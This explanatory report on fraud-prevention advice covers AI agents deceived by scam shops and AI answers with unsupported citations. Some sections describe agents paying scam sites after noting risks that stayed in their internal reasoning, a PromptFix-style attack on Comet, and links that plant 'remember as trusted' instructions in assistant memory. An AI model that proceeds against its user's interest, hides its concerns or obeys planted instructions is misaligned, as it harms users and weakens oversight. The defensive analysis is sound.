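*ScamWorld* covers a much broader range of frauds, including fake shops, investment sites and rentals, in 26 languages. Wu and colleagues gave agents ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, and started them on the relevant website. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or entering a password, though the money and personal data were not real. The table compares the agents' behavior with the same models' answers when the researchers asked them directly whether a site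 was a scam.

| Model | Deceived while doing a task | Recognised scam sites when asked | Called honest sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

Overall, the scam sites deceived the agents in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. When asked directly, the models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This resembles the results of phishing training, where people do well on a quiz and then click on phishing links at work. Both the agents and the employees are trying to finish another task and are not looking for fraud.

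The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the runs where the site deceived them, they had noted a specific risk and continued anyway. One agent paid 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. Their most common explanation was that the user had asked for the task, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

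The test had no human comparison, so it does not show whether agents are worse than people. It also used mostly fast, cheap models instead of the companies' strongest ones. The agents started on the scam site, so the 22% does not account for how rarely they might reach one. In the test of fake shops in AI answers, about 4 in 100 ChatGPT answers recommended a risky site. If agents found shops the same way, they would pay a fraudster in roughly 9 of every 1,000 purchases. That estimate is very rough, but it would be a high rate of fraud for ordinary shopping.

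### Where the user's rules could still apply

Someone who buys a watch online sees the site's address, the price, the checkout page and the payee's name, and can apply a rule of thumb to any of them. If they tell an agent to buy the watch instead, they see only their own request and, later, a receipt. The rules against odd addresses and implausible discounts are still correct, but the user has no chance to apply them.

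In a test described by CyberInsider, the security company Guardio Labs built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch. Comet found the watch, put it in the basket and filled in the payment details without asking the user. Hackread's *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack* adds that Comet also followed a link in a fake bank email and asked the user to enter their details on the fake login page. The user could have noticed the scam at that point, but had good reason to assume that the browser had checked the page.

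Software can also keep users from checking what it judges harmless. The Microsoft product in the trial with analysts normally closes emails it considers harmless to save analysts time. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, 50 of every 1,000 emails it closes are malicious, and no analyst sees them.

Users can still influence an agent's judgment when they write the request. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to "check before you pay or share details". Across the three models they tested, this cut the share of scams that deceived the agent by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to almost zero. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

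The warning also lowered the agents' completion rate on honest sites by 3 percentage points. If an agent made 1,000 purchases and 10 of the sites were fraudulent, the warning would prevent two or three frauds and stop about 30 honest purchases. That is worthwhile if the agent asks the user about those purchases, but irritating if it gives up on them. The 3-point drop is a difference of about five runs, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

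An agent that gets a warning may still not follow the other rules of thumb. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs, so they never checked the shop or the company independently. AI companies could build both the warning and independent checks into their agents, which would work better than expecting each user to remember to add the warning.

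### What approval prompts can restore

Many agents ask the user to approve important steps. AARP says that ChatGPT's agent asks for permission and that the user can interrupt it and take over the browser. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Other products leave out the approval. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff and closed deals without checking with them first. The market was among colleagues, so fraud was hardly a concern.

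Approval prompts are useful for more than catching fraud. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) describes a Visa test in which 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two succeeded 82% of the time. Many bought a product that didn't match what the shopper needed, which a quick look before payment could have caught. Roberts also notes that it is still unclear who is liable for an agent's unwanted purchases.

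A confirmation prompt may not give the user enough information to decide well. If it reads "Buy this watch from Walmart for $249?", the user cannot tell that the shop is fake. The agent may also not mention risks it has noticed. In *ScamWorld*, agents noted a specific risk and then went ahead in 220 runs. In 164 of those, the concern appeared only in the agent's internal reasoning, so a person who read only the messages it wrote along the way would have missed it.

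People will also get used to approving requests. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a year and one request is fraudulent, the user is right to approve the other 199, and will probably stop reading them well before the fraudulent one arrives. A better prompt would be rare and specific. It could appear only when the shop is new, the payment goes to a private individual, the site adds a fee, or the agent has noted a concern. It should show the web address and the payee as the payment system records them, because the agent's own description may repeat what the fraudster wrote.

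A spending limit works without any attention from the user, as long as the payment system enforces it. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes digital wallets for agents that let users set a maximum amount. Writing the limit in the request is much weaker, since some agents in *ScamWorld* treated it as permission to spend up to that amount. Even an enforced limit only caps the loss, because a fake shop that charges less than the limit still gets paid.

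### One error, millions of users

People make different mistakes. If a million people get the same fraudulent message, some will notice the odd address, some will ask a relative, and some will be too busy to read it. If they all ask the same assistant, their mistakes are no longer independent. An assistant that misses 3% of scams is much better than most people, but if a fraudster finds a message it misses, nearly everybody who asks could get the same wrong verdict. Hackread reports that Guardio's researchers give the same warning about agents, because a fraudster who can deceive one model can reuse the trick on millions of users.

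The danger is real but easy to overstate. Assistants' answers vary between queries, so the same message would not always get the same verdict. Fraudsters also already reuse messages that work on people. A company can correct an assistant's error for all its users at once, while the hospital in San Diego could not get most of its staff to read a short lesson.

Asking a second assistant may not help. Topcuoglu and colleagues tried every combination of their models, and none beat the best result from a single model. The assistants probably tend to miss the same messages. Information from outside the message, such as whether the parcel company really has a parcel for this person, would be a more independent check.

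The more serious limit of scam checks is that people use them only when they have doubts. In San Diego, 3 in 10 untrained people clicked on the email about holidays, and presumably most of them saw no reason to ask about it. An assistant that checked every message automatically would reach them, but without users' suspicion to narrow down the messages, a much smaller share of those it checked would be frauds. If 10 in 1,000 messages were frauds instead of 250, only about 20% of its warnings would be right at the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

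## "Check the AI's sources": whether people do it and whether it helps

Advice about AI answers usually includes checking the sources, which seems easy because many answers come with links. But the advice protects people only if they open the links and the linked pages are trustworthy and support the answer's claims.

### How often people open the links

The best data on whether people check an AI's sources come from Lieb's analysis for the Pew Research Center, which used the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. The table shows what people did next.

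| Next step | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

For every 1,000 visits to pages with a summary, people clicked on its sources about 10 times and on ordinary results about 80 times, compared with 150 clicks on results for every 1,000 visits to pages without a summary.

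The 1% is approximate. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some summaries may have changed by then. It also counted only the first three links in each summary, though it probably missed few clicks, since people had to click to see any further links. Some people also click because they want to read more, not because they are checking the summary.

People might click less on pages with summaries because summaries appear for different kinds of questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tested this on the same browsing records. After they adjusted for the length and form of each search and for how often each person tends to click, people still clicked less on pages with summaries. An experiment described in ProMarket provides stronger evidence that the summaries cause the drop. In early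 2026, researchers recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries for a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, the appearance of a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%.

People say they would click on sources much more often than browsing records show. In an Ipsos study for British online publishers, reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, and 34% said so about a Google search with an AI summary. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the study asked about links to news publishers while the browsing records cover every kind of search. But that probably doesn't explain a gap between 34% and 1%, and people tend to overstate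 how careful they are.

Not clicking is often sensible. Someone who asks what time a match starts loses little if the answer is wrong. Checking every source would also take longer than the answer saves. In a large study of Google's summaries from spring 2026, the average summary made about 13 factual claims and cited 8 pages. At a minute to open and skim each page, checking one answer would take eight minutes. The browsing records don't show whether people check more often when money or health is at stake.

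Links may reassure people who never open them. According to Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), trust in an AI answer depends on which news brands it cites. A brand name next to a claim is therefore a cue, like the browser padlock, and is useful only if the brand's page supports the claim.

### Whether the linked pages support the answer

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they kept opinion apart from fact, and whether they avoided adding opinions of their own.

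They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers. These were claims that the cited page did not support, answers without sources, and claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
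| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average for sourcing would be about 18%. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source but linked to another site or to nothing. The EBU suspects the request caused this, so the 72% may overstate how badly Gemini performs for the public.

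Some faults would mislead even a person who glanced at the links. Finland's Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. In an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three of them. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced some links to pages that did not exist. A user who opened one on a broadcaster's site might conclude that the broadcaster had removed the story.

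The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, because assistants compete with them for readers and they want AI companies to link to them more prominently. But they published many of the faulty answers, and whether a page is missing doesn't depend on their judgment.

The study followed up one the BBC published in February 2025. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The AI companies have replaced their models since the test, so the error rates may be quite different now.

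Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular Google searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI summaries. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each claim with all the pages its summary cited. About 89% of the claims matched the cited pages. For 7.0%, none of the pages mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other.

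The true rate of unsupported claims is between about 5% and 11%, because the software didn't read videos or social media posts, which may have supported some of the claims it marked as unsupported. At 11%, a summary with 13 claims has one or two unsupported claims on average. The software found support for every claim in only 42% of the summaries.

A claim that is missing from the cited pages can still be true. Weather forecasts did worst in the test because the web pages had changed before the software read them. A missing claim is therefore a fairly weak warning, and someone who treated every such claim as false would reject many true ones. A contradiction between a claim and its cited page is a much stronger warning, but people who read only the summary can't notice it.

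Xu and colleagues found little relationship between a cited site's credibility and whether the AI summary reported it correctly. The cited sites were reasonably good, with only 14% of the links leading to social media and video platforms, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of search results. But the top search result was slightly more credible on average than the cited pages, so a person who simply opened it would have found a source about as credible.

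Sometimes an AI answer cites no sources to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 of Google's summaries on medical questions, and 327 of them (9%) cited none. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were less likely to get sources, although people need sources most for those questions.

### When the linked page is false

Opening the links catches some errors and makes others look true.

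| What is wrong with the answer | What a person finds on opening the link |
|---|---|
| The assistant added a claim | The page does not mention it |
| The assistant misread the page | The page contradicts the answer |
| The assistant invented the link | An error message |
| A fraudster planted the page | The same false claim, which now seems confirmed |

Checking sources therefore works better against the assistant's own mistakes than against deliberate deception. When scammers plant a phone number online, for example, the number in the AI answer usually matches the one on the cited page, so checking the page usually won't expose the scam.

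An AI can also cite a source that readers would reject if they knew more about it. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots passed on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech news site that the Czech army's secret service had linked to Russian disinformation. Someone who opened that link would see an ordinary-looking news site, and would have to leave it and look up who runs it to learn what is wrong with it.

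### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about it. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site and trusted features such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the organisation behind the site, and reached better conclusions in much less time.

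People can learn this habit. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in high school government classes in one US school district. The 499 students did online tasks before and after the lessons, and those who had the lessons improved more at judging credibility than students in matched classes without them. However, the students knew that the tasks were about credibility, just as volunteers in phishing quizzes know that some of the emails are fake, so the study doesn't show whether they would become suspicious unprompted.

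Searching can also make people more likely to believe falsehoods. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people to judge recent news articles. People who searched online to evaluate a false article were more likely to believe it than those who did not. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality pages. None of these three studies tested AI answers, but the last one describes the problem that planted pages create.

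Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that 70% of US adults use search engines to get news at least some of the time. Common reasons are to verify a story or find out more about it.

Lateral reading works because other pages usually have different authors, who would not all repeat the same lie. Suppose that assistants give out 1,000 phone numbers, 50 of them false, and that people look for each number on a second page. If 90% of the genuine numbers and only 2% of the false ones appear there, 855 genuine numbers and one false number pass the check, so a number that passes is almost certainly genuine. But if a fraudster has planted the numbers so widely that 80% of the false ones appear on a second page, 40 false numbers pass. Then 4.5% of the 895 numbers that pass are false, hardly better than the 5% before anyone checked.

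Lateral reading is therefore much more reliable for some questions than for others. A fraudster can fill the web with pages about an airline's "rebooking line", but cannot easily change what newspapers, regulators and encyclopedias have published about a well-known company. Searching for the name of the website or organisation works better than searching for the claim, which tends to bring up pages that repeat it. A new fake shop with an invented name may have no independent coverage, and that absence is a reason for caution.

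AI-written pages may make it harder to check an AI's sources. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study of 712 questions in which a detector classified about 16% of the sources cited by four assistants as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but several AI rewrites of the same original count as only one source.

### Asking more than one assistant

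Asking a second assistant takes less effort than reading eight web pages. Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, tested how far assistants agree. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that the company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 answers.

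The answers contained a recurring factual conflict for 86% of the questions. The rate was 97% for questions that compared two products and 75% for simple factual questions. Disagreement is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, because a shopper who investigated every conflict would be investigating most purchases. But the 86% comes from eight versions of the assistants, and someone who compared only two would see fewer conflicts.

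Agreement between assistants can be more informative than disagreement. Of the 913 answers with a price that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listing, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. If two assistants each got a price wrong 15% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be right 72% of the time. They would rarely give the same wrong price, so a price that both gave would very likely be correct.

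The errors are unrelated only if the assistants rely on different pages, which they do to some extent. *User First Intelligence* also cites a comparison of 11,500 searches, in which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini shared on average less than a fifth of their sources. But a fraudster who plants a number on dozens of sites is trying to reach all of these services. Gemini and Google both showed one of the planted numbers that ZeroFox found.

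Asking the same assistant again can also help, preferably in a new chat, because a second answer in the same conversation is likely to build on the first. In Product.ai's test, Gemini's free version gave inconsistent answers to the same question 29% of the time. If an assistant gives a false phone number in 2% of its answers, most people who get that number would see a different one on a second attempt. They would then know to check, though not which number was right. Asking again doesn't reveal an error that the assistant makes every time.

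In Product.ai's test, the rate of what it calls costly errors varied widely by assistant. Among paid versions, it was 14% for Perplexity, 17% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The free version of Claude did much worse than the paid one, at 44%, while the free version of Gemini did about the same, at 56%. Product.ai has an interest in showing that shoppers need a checking service, but its head of search product recommended using AI to explore and then confirming the details with several tools or on the manufacturer's website, which requires no such service.

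### A recommendation that comes from the assistant's memory

Many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. A user who mentions once that they are vegetarian, for example, might get suitable recipes for months. If someone else can write to that memory, they can influence later answers without planting anything on the web.

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already trying this. It works as follows:

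1. A company puts a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on its website or in an email.
2. The button is a link to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and the link contains a ready-written request.
3. A user clicks on the button, and the assistant opens with the request already filled in.
4. The request asks for a summary of the page, and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
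5. If the assistant stores this, it treats the instruction as the user's own preference in later conversations.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies trying to promote themselves, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, so adding one takes almost no skill, and a fraudster could use the same tools.

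Checking an answer's sources does not reveal an instruction stored in the assistant's memory, because the instruction is not on any page the answer cites. If a user asks which accounting program to buy, the assistant could cite five genuine reviews and report each one correctly, but choose those five because its memory contains an instruction to favour one company. Lateral reading would confirm that the reviews are real, but would not show which competitors the assistant had left out.

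Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory or anyone's purchases. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported tricks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The 50 requests come only from links in emails, so they don't show how many websites have such buttons.

Microsoft advises people to hover over such buttons before clicking, check what their assistant has stored, and delete anything they don't remember adding. Hovering is the weakest of these precautions because people have to read a long web address, and phones don't offer it. Checking the memory is more reliable, since an entry that names an unfamiliar company as a trusted source is easy to recognise, but few people will do it regularly because nothing reminds them to. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, which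 works only if the explanation mentions the stored entry.

Comparing assistants helps more here than it does against planted web pages, because the stored entry affects only the assistant that opened the link. A user can also ask again with memory switched off. A different recommendation would suggest that something in memory had affected the first one.

The companies could solve most of the problem themselves by requiring the user's confirmation before a request that arrives through a link can change the assistant's memory. People rarely want a stranger's website to edit that memory, so the confirmation would seldom interrupt anything they meant to do.

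## Rules that may last: call back, refuse certain requests, wait

Someone who checks a sender, spelling, a padlock or a cited web page is checking something a fraudster may have made and can easily remake. A rule may therefore last longer if it depends on what someone asks for, or on a contact chosen beforehand, than if it depends on how a message looks. Fraudsters can polish a message, but they still have to make the request, because that is how they get the money. They also can't change the phone number printed on a person's bank card.

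If the hypothesis is right, fraudsters should have to work harder to beat such rules, for example by stopping people from following them or by collecting the money another way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is the US consumer protection agency, and the FBI publish advice of this kind, along with reports from victims that show how fraudsters respond. They offer much less evidence that the advice works. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). But attempts have probably grown too, and nobody knows what the losses would have been without the advice.

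### Call back on a number you already have

The call-back rule is to hang up or stop replying, then reach the person or organisation through contact details one already had. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) advises people who get an unexpected call to hang up and dial a number they know is real. Military Consumer, an official US website for military families, suggests using the number on a bank statement and warns against using any number the caller provides.

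People who call back can let the real bank tell them whether a message is honest, instead of judging it from cues. If the message turns out to be genuine, they have only made an extra phone call, not left an invoice unpaid. They can therefore follow the rule every time without getting better at spotting fraud.

Call-back advice differs on where people should get the number. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises people to hang up, research the organisation's contact details and call the number. People who look up a number now often read an AI answer, and fraudsters plant false numbers in those answers. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends using a phone number or app that the person already trusts, which avoids this problem.

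*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case in which calling back exposed the fraud, but too late. In May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she couldn't find her daughter at the shop where the man had promised to release her, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

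Del Mastro had the right number from the start, but the man gave her little chance to use it. He ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave. The FTC describes the same tactic in other frauds, where keeping people on the phone makes it harder for them to think and stops them from talking to a calmer friend or relative. Among older adults who reported losing $10,000 or more in 2024 to someone posing as a business or government agency, 41% said the fraud began with a phone call and 15% said it began with an online ad or pop-up, typically a false Microsoft or Apple warning with a number to call. Someone who has learned only to distrust incoming calls would not be prepared for a warning like that.

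Fraudsters also pose as the authorities a worried person might turn to. Some claim to be from the FTC, sometimes using the names of real staff. A fake Microsoft technician may transfer the victim to a fake FTC officer. In July 2026, the FBI updated a warning about criminals who impersonate staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center. They use AI-generated videos and imitation websites, and they target people who have already lost money to fraud.

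All this is more work than fixing a misspelling, as the hypothesis predicts, and none of it changes the number on the card. But it means the rule tends to fail when a person is too frightened to hang up.

Employers can partly solve this by making the call compulsory. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker had suspected phishing, but the familiar faces were reassuring. If the company had required a call to a number on file before any large payment to a new account, the worker would have had a reason to call without doubting the boss. People at home have nobody to impose such a rule, and some have no working number to call, like the traveller whose airline had let the number on her tickets lapse.

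### Refuse to read out a code

Some requests are strong evidence of fraud by themselves, such as a request for a one-time code, the number a bank or website sends to check that the person logging in is the account holder. Military Consumer advises that no legitimate caller, including one from a bank's fraud department, will ask for it.

The advantage of this rule is that it rarely raises false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people get a call that seems to come from their bank, 10 of the callers are fraudsters, and 8 of those ask for a code. If real banks never ask for one, the rule raises 8 warnings, all of them right. The cue-based rule in the earlier example also caught 8 frauds out of 10, but only 7% of its warnings were right. The advantage disappears if honest companies start asking people who call them to read out codes, much as Microsoft's many domains made it harder to judge an address.

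There is one exception, which ConsumerAffairs (2026) spells out. A person who requested the code by logging in should type it into the app or website they were already using. Fraudsters exploit this exception with a fake login page, as Synovus, a US bank, explains. The attack works roughly like this:

1. The victim follows a link to a copy of the bank's website and types in a password.
2. The fraudster enters the password on the bank's real website.
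3. The bank sends a genuine code to the victim's phone.
4. The victim types the code into the fake page.
5. The fraudster enters the code on the real website before it expires, and gets in.

The victim never reads the code to anyone but types it where the exception seems to allow. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes ads that imitate AI assistants to steal both passwords and codes. Fraudsters can also take over a person's phone number (SIM swapping) and receive the codes directly. Refusing to read out a code therefore stops a dishonest caller, but it doesn't prevent these other kinds of theft.

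### Refuse to move money "to keep it safe"

Another warning sign is a request to move money in order to protect it. Military Consumer treats any such request as a scam. This fraud deserves its own rule because the losses can be enormous. The number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing $10,000 or more to impostors rose from 1,790 in 2020 to 8,269 in 2024. Among those who lost more than $100,000, combined losses rose from $55 million to $445 million, according to the FTC. The agency says these people think they are fixing a problem rather than paying a stranger, so often the only limit on the loss is how much money they have.

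But "to keep it safe" is part of the lure, and fraudsters can change it. They also tell people that a transfer will clear their name or help catch criminals. The FTC's broader rule is never to send money in response to an unexpected call or message, whatever the reason. This rule is more likely to last because it covers any story a fraudster could invent. It is also stricter, since a real charity or debt collector may get in touch unexpectedly, but the person can still pay after calling back.

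### Refuse to pay by gift card

Gift cards suit fraudsters because a victim only has to read out the numbers on the back, and the money is hard to recover. In a 2024 alert, the FBI advises people not to send gift cards, cryptocurrency or other assets to strangers, or to people they have met only online or by phone. The rule about gift cards still produces almost no false alarms, because courts don't collect bail in gift cards. But it misses most of the largest frauds. Older adults who lost $10,000 or more to impostors in 2024 most often reported paying with cryptocurrency (33%), by bank transfer (20%) or in cash (16%). About 21% of reports of losses above $100,000 mentioned gold, which some victims handed to couriers.

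So fraudsters can get around this rule, as they did with the padlock, but the result is less harmful. The padlock came to reassure people on fake sites, whereas a warning about gift cards is still correct whenever it applies, though it applies less often. But someone who has learned that "scammers want gift cards" may feel safe when the caller asks for a bank transfer instead. A longer list of suspicious payment methods would help only until fraudsters found another, so the rule about unexpected requests for any payment is better to teach.

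### Agree a family code word

People can no longer trust a relative's voice on the phone. According to Arshad, the security company McAfee needed only three seconds of speech to make a clone that was an 85% match to the original. The FBI therefore advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase, as does Kimberly Hyun, a University of Cincinnati researcher who studies how voices persuade people.

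The same FBI alert recommends listening closely to the caller's tone and choice of words, and looking for distorted hands or unrealistic teeth in images. Those tips become less useful as the software improves, but a code word works even if the imitation is perfect.

The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* suggests asking something only the real person would know, such as where they spent last Thanksgiving. This requires no preparation, but the answer may be in a photo that the relative posted. A code word is safer if the family never writes it anywhere public, though people have to agree on it beforehand and remember it while panicking. Neither the FBI nor Hyun offers evidence on how many families have a code word or how often one has stopped a fraud.

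Del Mastro's case shows how a fraudster can get around a code word. The man played a short recording of the "daughter" and then did the talking himself, so there was nobody to ask for the word. Only calling the daughter would have worked. A code word is more useful when the supposed relative stays on the line and claims to have lost their phone.

Scams that use AI to imitate a relative also seem to account for a small part of the money lost. Huffman reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. Investment scams made up more than $632 million of that, leaving around $260 million for all other types. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, 12% of reported scams involved AI, though some victims may not have realised AI was used. A code word is still worth having, because agreeing on one takes a minute and it almost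 never raises a false alarm.

### Wait before paying

Fraudsters press people to act quickly and secretly, and waiting removes that pressure. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the FTC's latest advice, from November 2026, is to pause, verify and report. The question is whether teaching people to pause changes what they do.

The main experiment on this is in *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen, Dinger and colleagues, 2017). It compared two kinds of training among 355 students, faculty and staff at a US university, all of whom already received regular advice about phishing rules. One kind taught rules and cues, and the other taught "mindfulness", meaning pausing to consider a message's context before judging it. Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone simulated phishing emails, some generic and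 some customised.

People who had learned to pause were better at avoiding phishing. They improved most if they were confident of spotting it, reported paying little attention to email, or saw little risk online. Robinson's *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training* reports that about 24% of untrained people fell for phishing, compared with 11.8% of those trained in rules and 7.5% of those trained in both rules and pausing. Adding pause training to the rules would therefore mean 43 fewer victims per 1,000 people. The San Diego lessons prevented between 9 and 17 clicks per 1,000 people compared with no lessons.

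According to Ryan Wright, one of the researchers, the training was "38 percent more effective" (Newman, 2018, *How mindfulness can help prevent hacks, and four more cybersecurity tips*). The figure seems to refer to the drop in victims, which is 36% by Robinson's numbers. The share of people who avoided the phishing rose only from 88.2% to 92.5%.

The experiment was also small. Even if the researchers had split all 355 people evenly between the two kinds of training, the gap between 11.8% and 7.5% would be about eight people. A simple comparison of groups that size could not rule out chance.

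It is also unclear whether pausing was what helped. Robinson describes the technique as "stop, think, and check", and checking usually means phoning someone to confirm the request, so the training included something close to the call-back rule. A person who pauses and then only rereads the email may gain much less.

Nguyen got a similar result with 453 undergraduates in *Learning Not to Take the Bait*. Students taught to pause were better at telling phishing from honest emails than those taught rules, and they fell for fewer mock phishing emails sent one week and eight weeks after the training. But the ability to tell the emails apart faded at about the same rate in both groups. With either training, students who kept practising after mastering the material were less likely to fall for the mock phishing. This isn't a fully independent replication, because Jensen co-authored the journal version,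 Nguyen, Jensen and Day (2023).

The large trials in companies and hospitals give reason to doubt that a lesson on pausing would work as well on busy employees. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking once raised the chance of clicking again more among staff who engaged with the training page than among those who dismissed it. That is a bad sign for any lesson that depends on people taking it in.

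Waiting before a payment is probably easier than pausing before every link. An office worker may open 50 emails a day, but seldom sends money to somebody new because of an unexpected message. Waiting a day on those few occasions is a small burden, and it gives the person time to tell someone, which FTC (2024) also recommends. But no experiment here directly tests waiting before a payment.

Waiting does little against slow frauds. A fake investment adviser can spend months gaining someone's trust, and will let them take time over the decision. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

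### Logins that refuse a false site

All the rules so far depend on a person remembering them under pressure. Passkeys and password managers don't. A password manager won't fill in a password on a fake site. A passkey goes further, because there is no password to type. For a bank, it works like this:

1. When the customer sets up the passkey, their phone generates a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays on the customer's own devices, and the bank gets the public key.
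2. To log the customer in, the bank's website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the phone the address of the site that is asking, and the phone looks for a passkey created for that address.
4. The customer unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN. The phone then uses the private key to sign the challenge and the site's address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them.

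On a fake site, the phone finds no matching passkey at step 3, even if the site's address is only one letter off. A fraudster who forwards the bank's challenge to the victim gains nothing, because any signature would contain the wrong address. Reusing a recorded signature also fails, because the bank sends a new challenge every time.

| What the fraudster does | One-time code by text | Password manager | Passkey |
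|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and asks for the login details | Works if the person reads out the code | Works if the person looks up the password and reads it out | Fails, because there is nothing to read out |
| Sends the person to a fake login page | Works if the person types in the code | Fails unless the person copies the password across by hand | Fails |
| Takes over the phone number | Works | Doesn't reveal the password | Doesn't reveal the passkey |
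| Persuades the person to send money | Works | Works | Works |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in 2026, in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, that it now recommends passkeys wherever a service supports them, and two-step verification elsewhere. Biometric Update's *UK NCSC formally recommends switch to passkeys, reversing decades of guidance* quotes the agency as saying passkeys should be consumers' "first choice of login". The NCSC had earlier held back because passkeys still had problems, and it wanted faster progress before recommending them with confidence.

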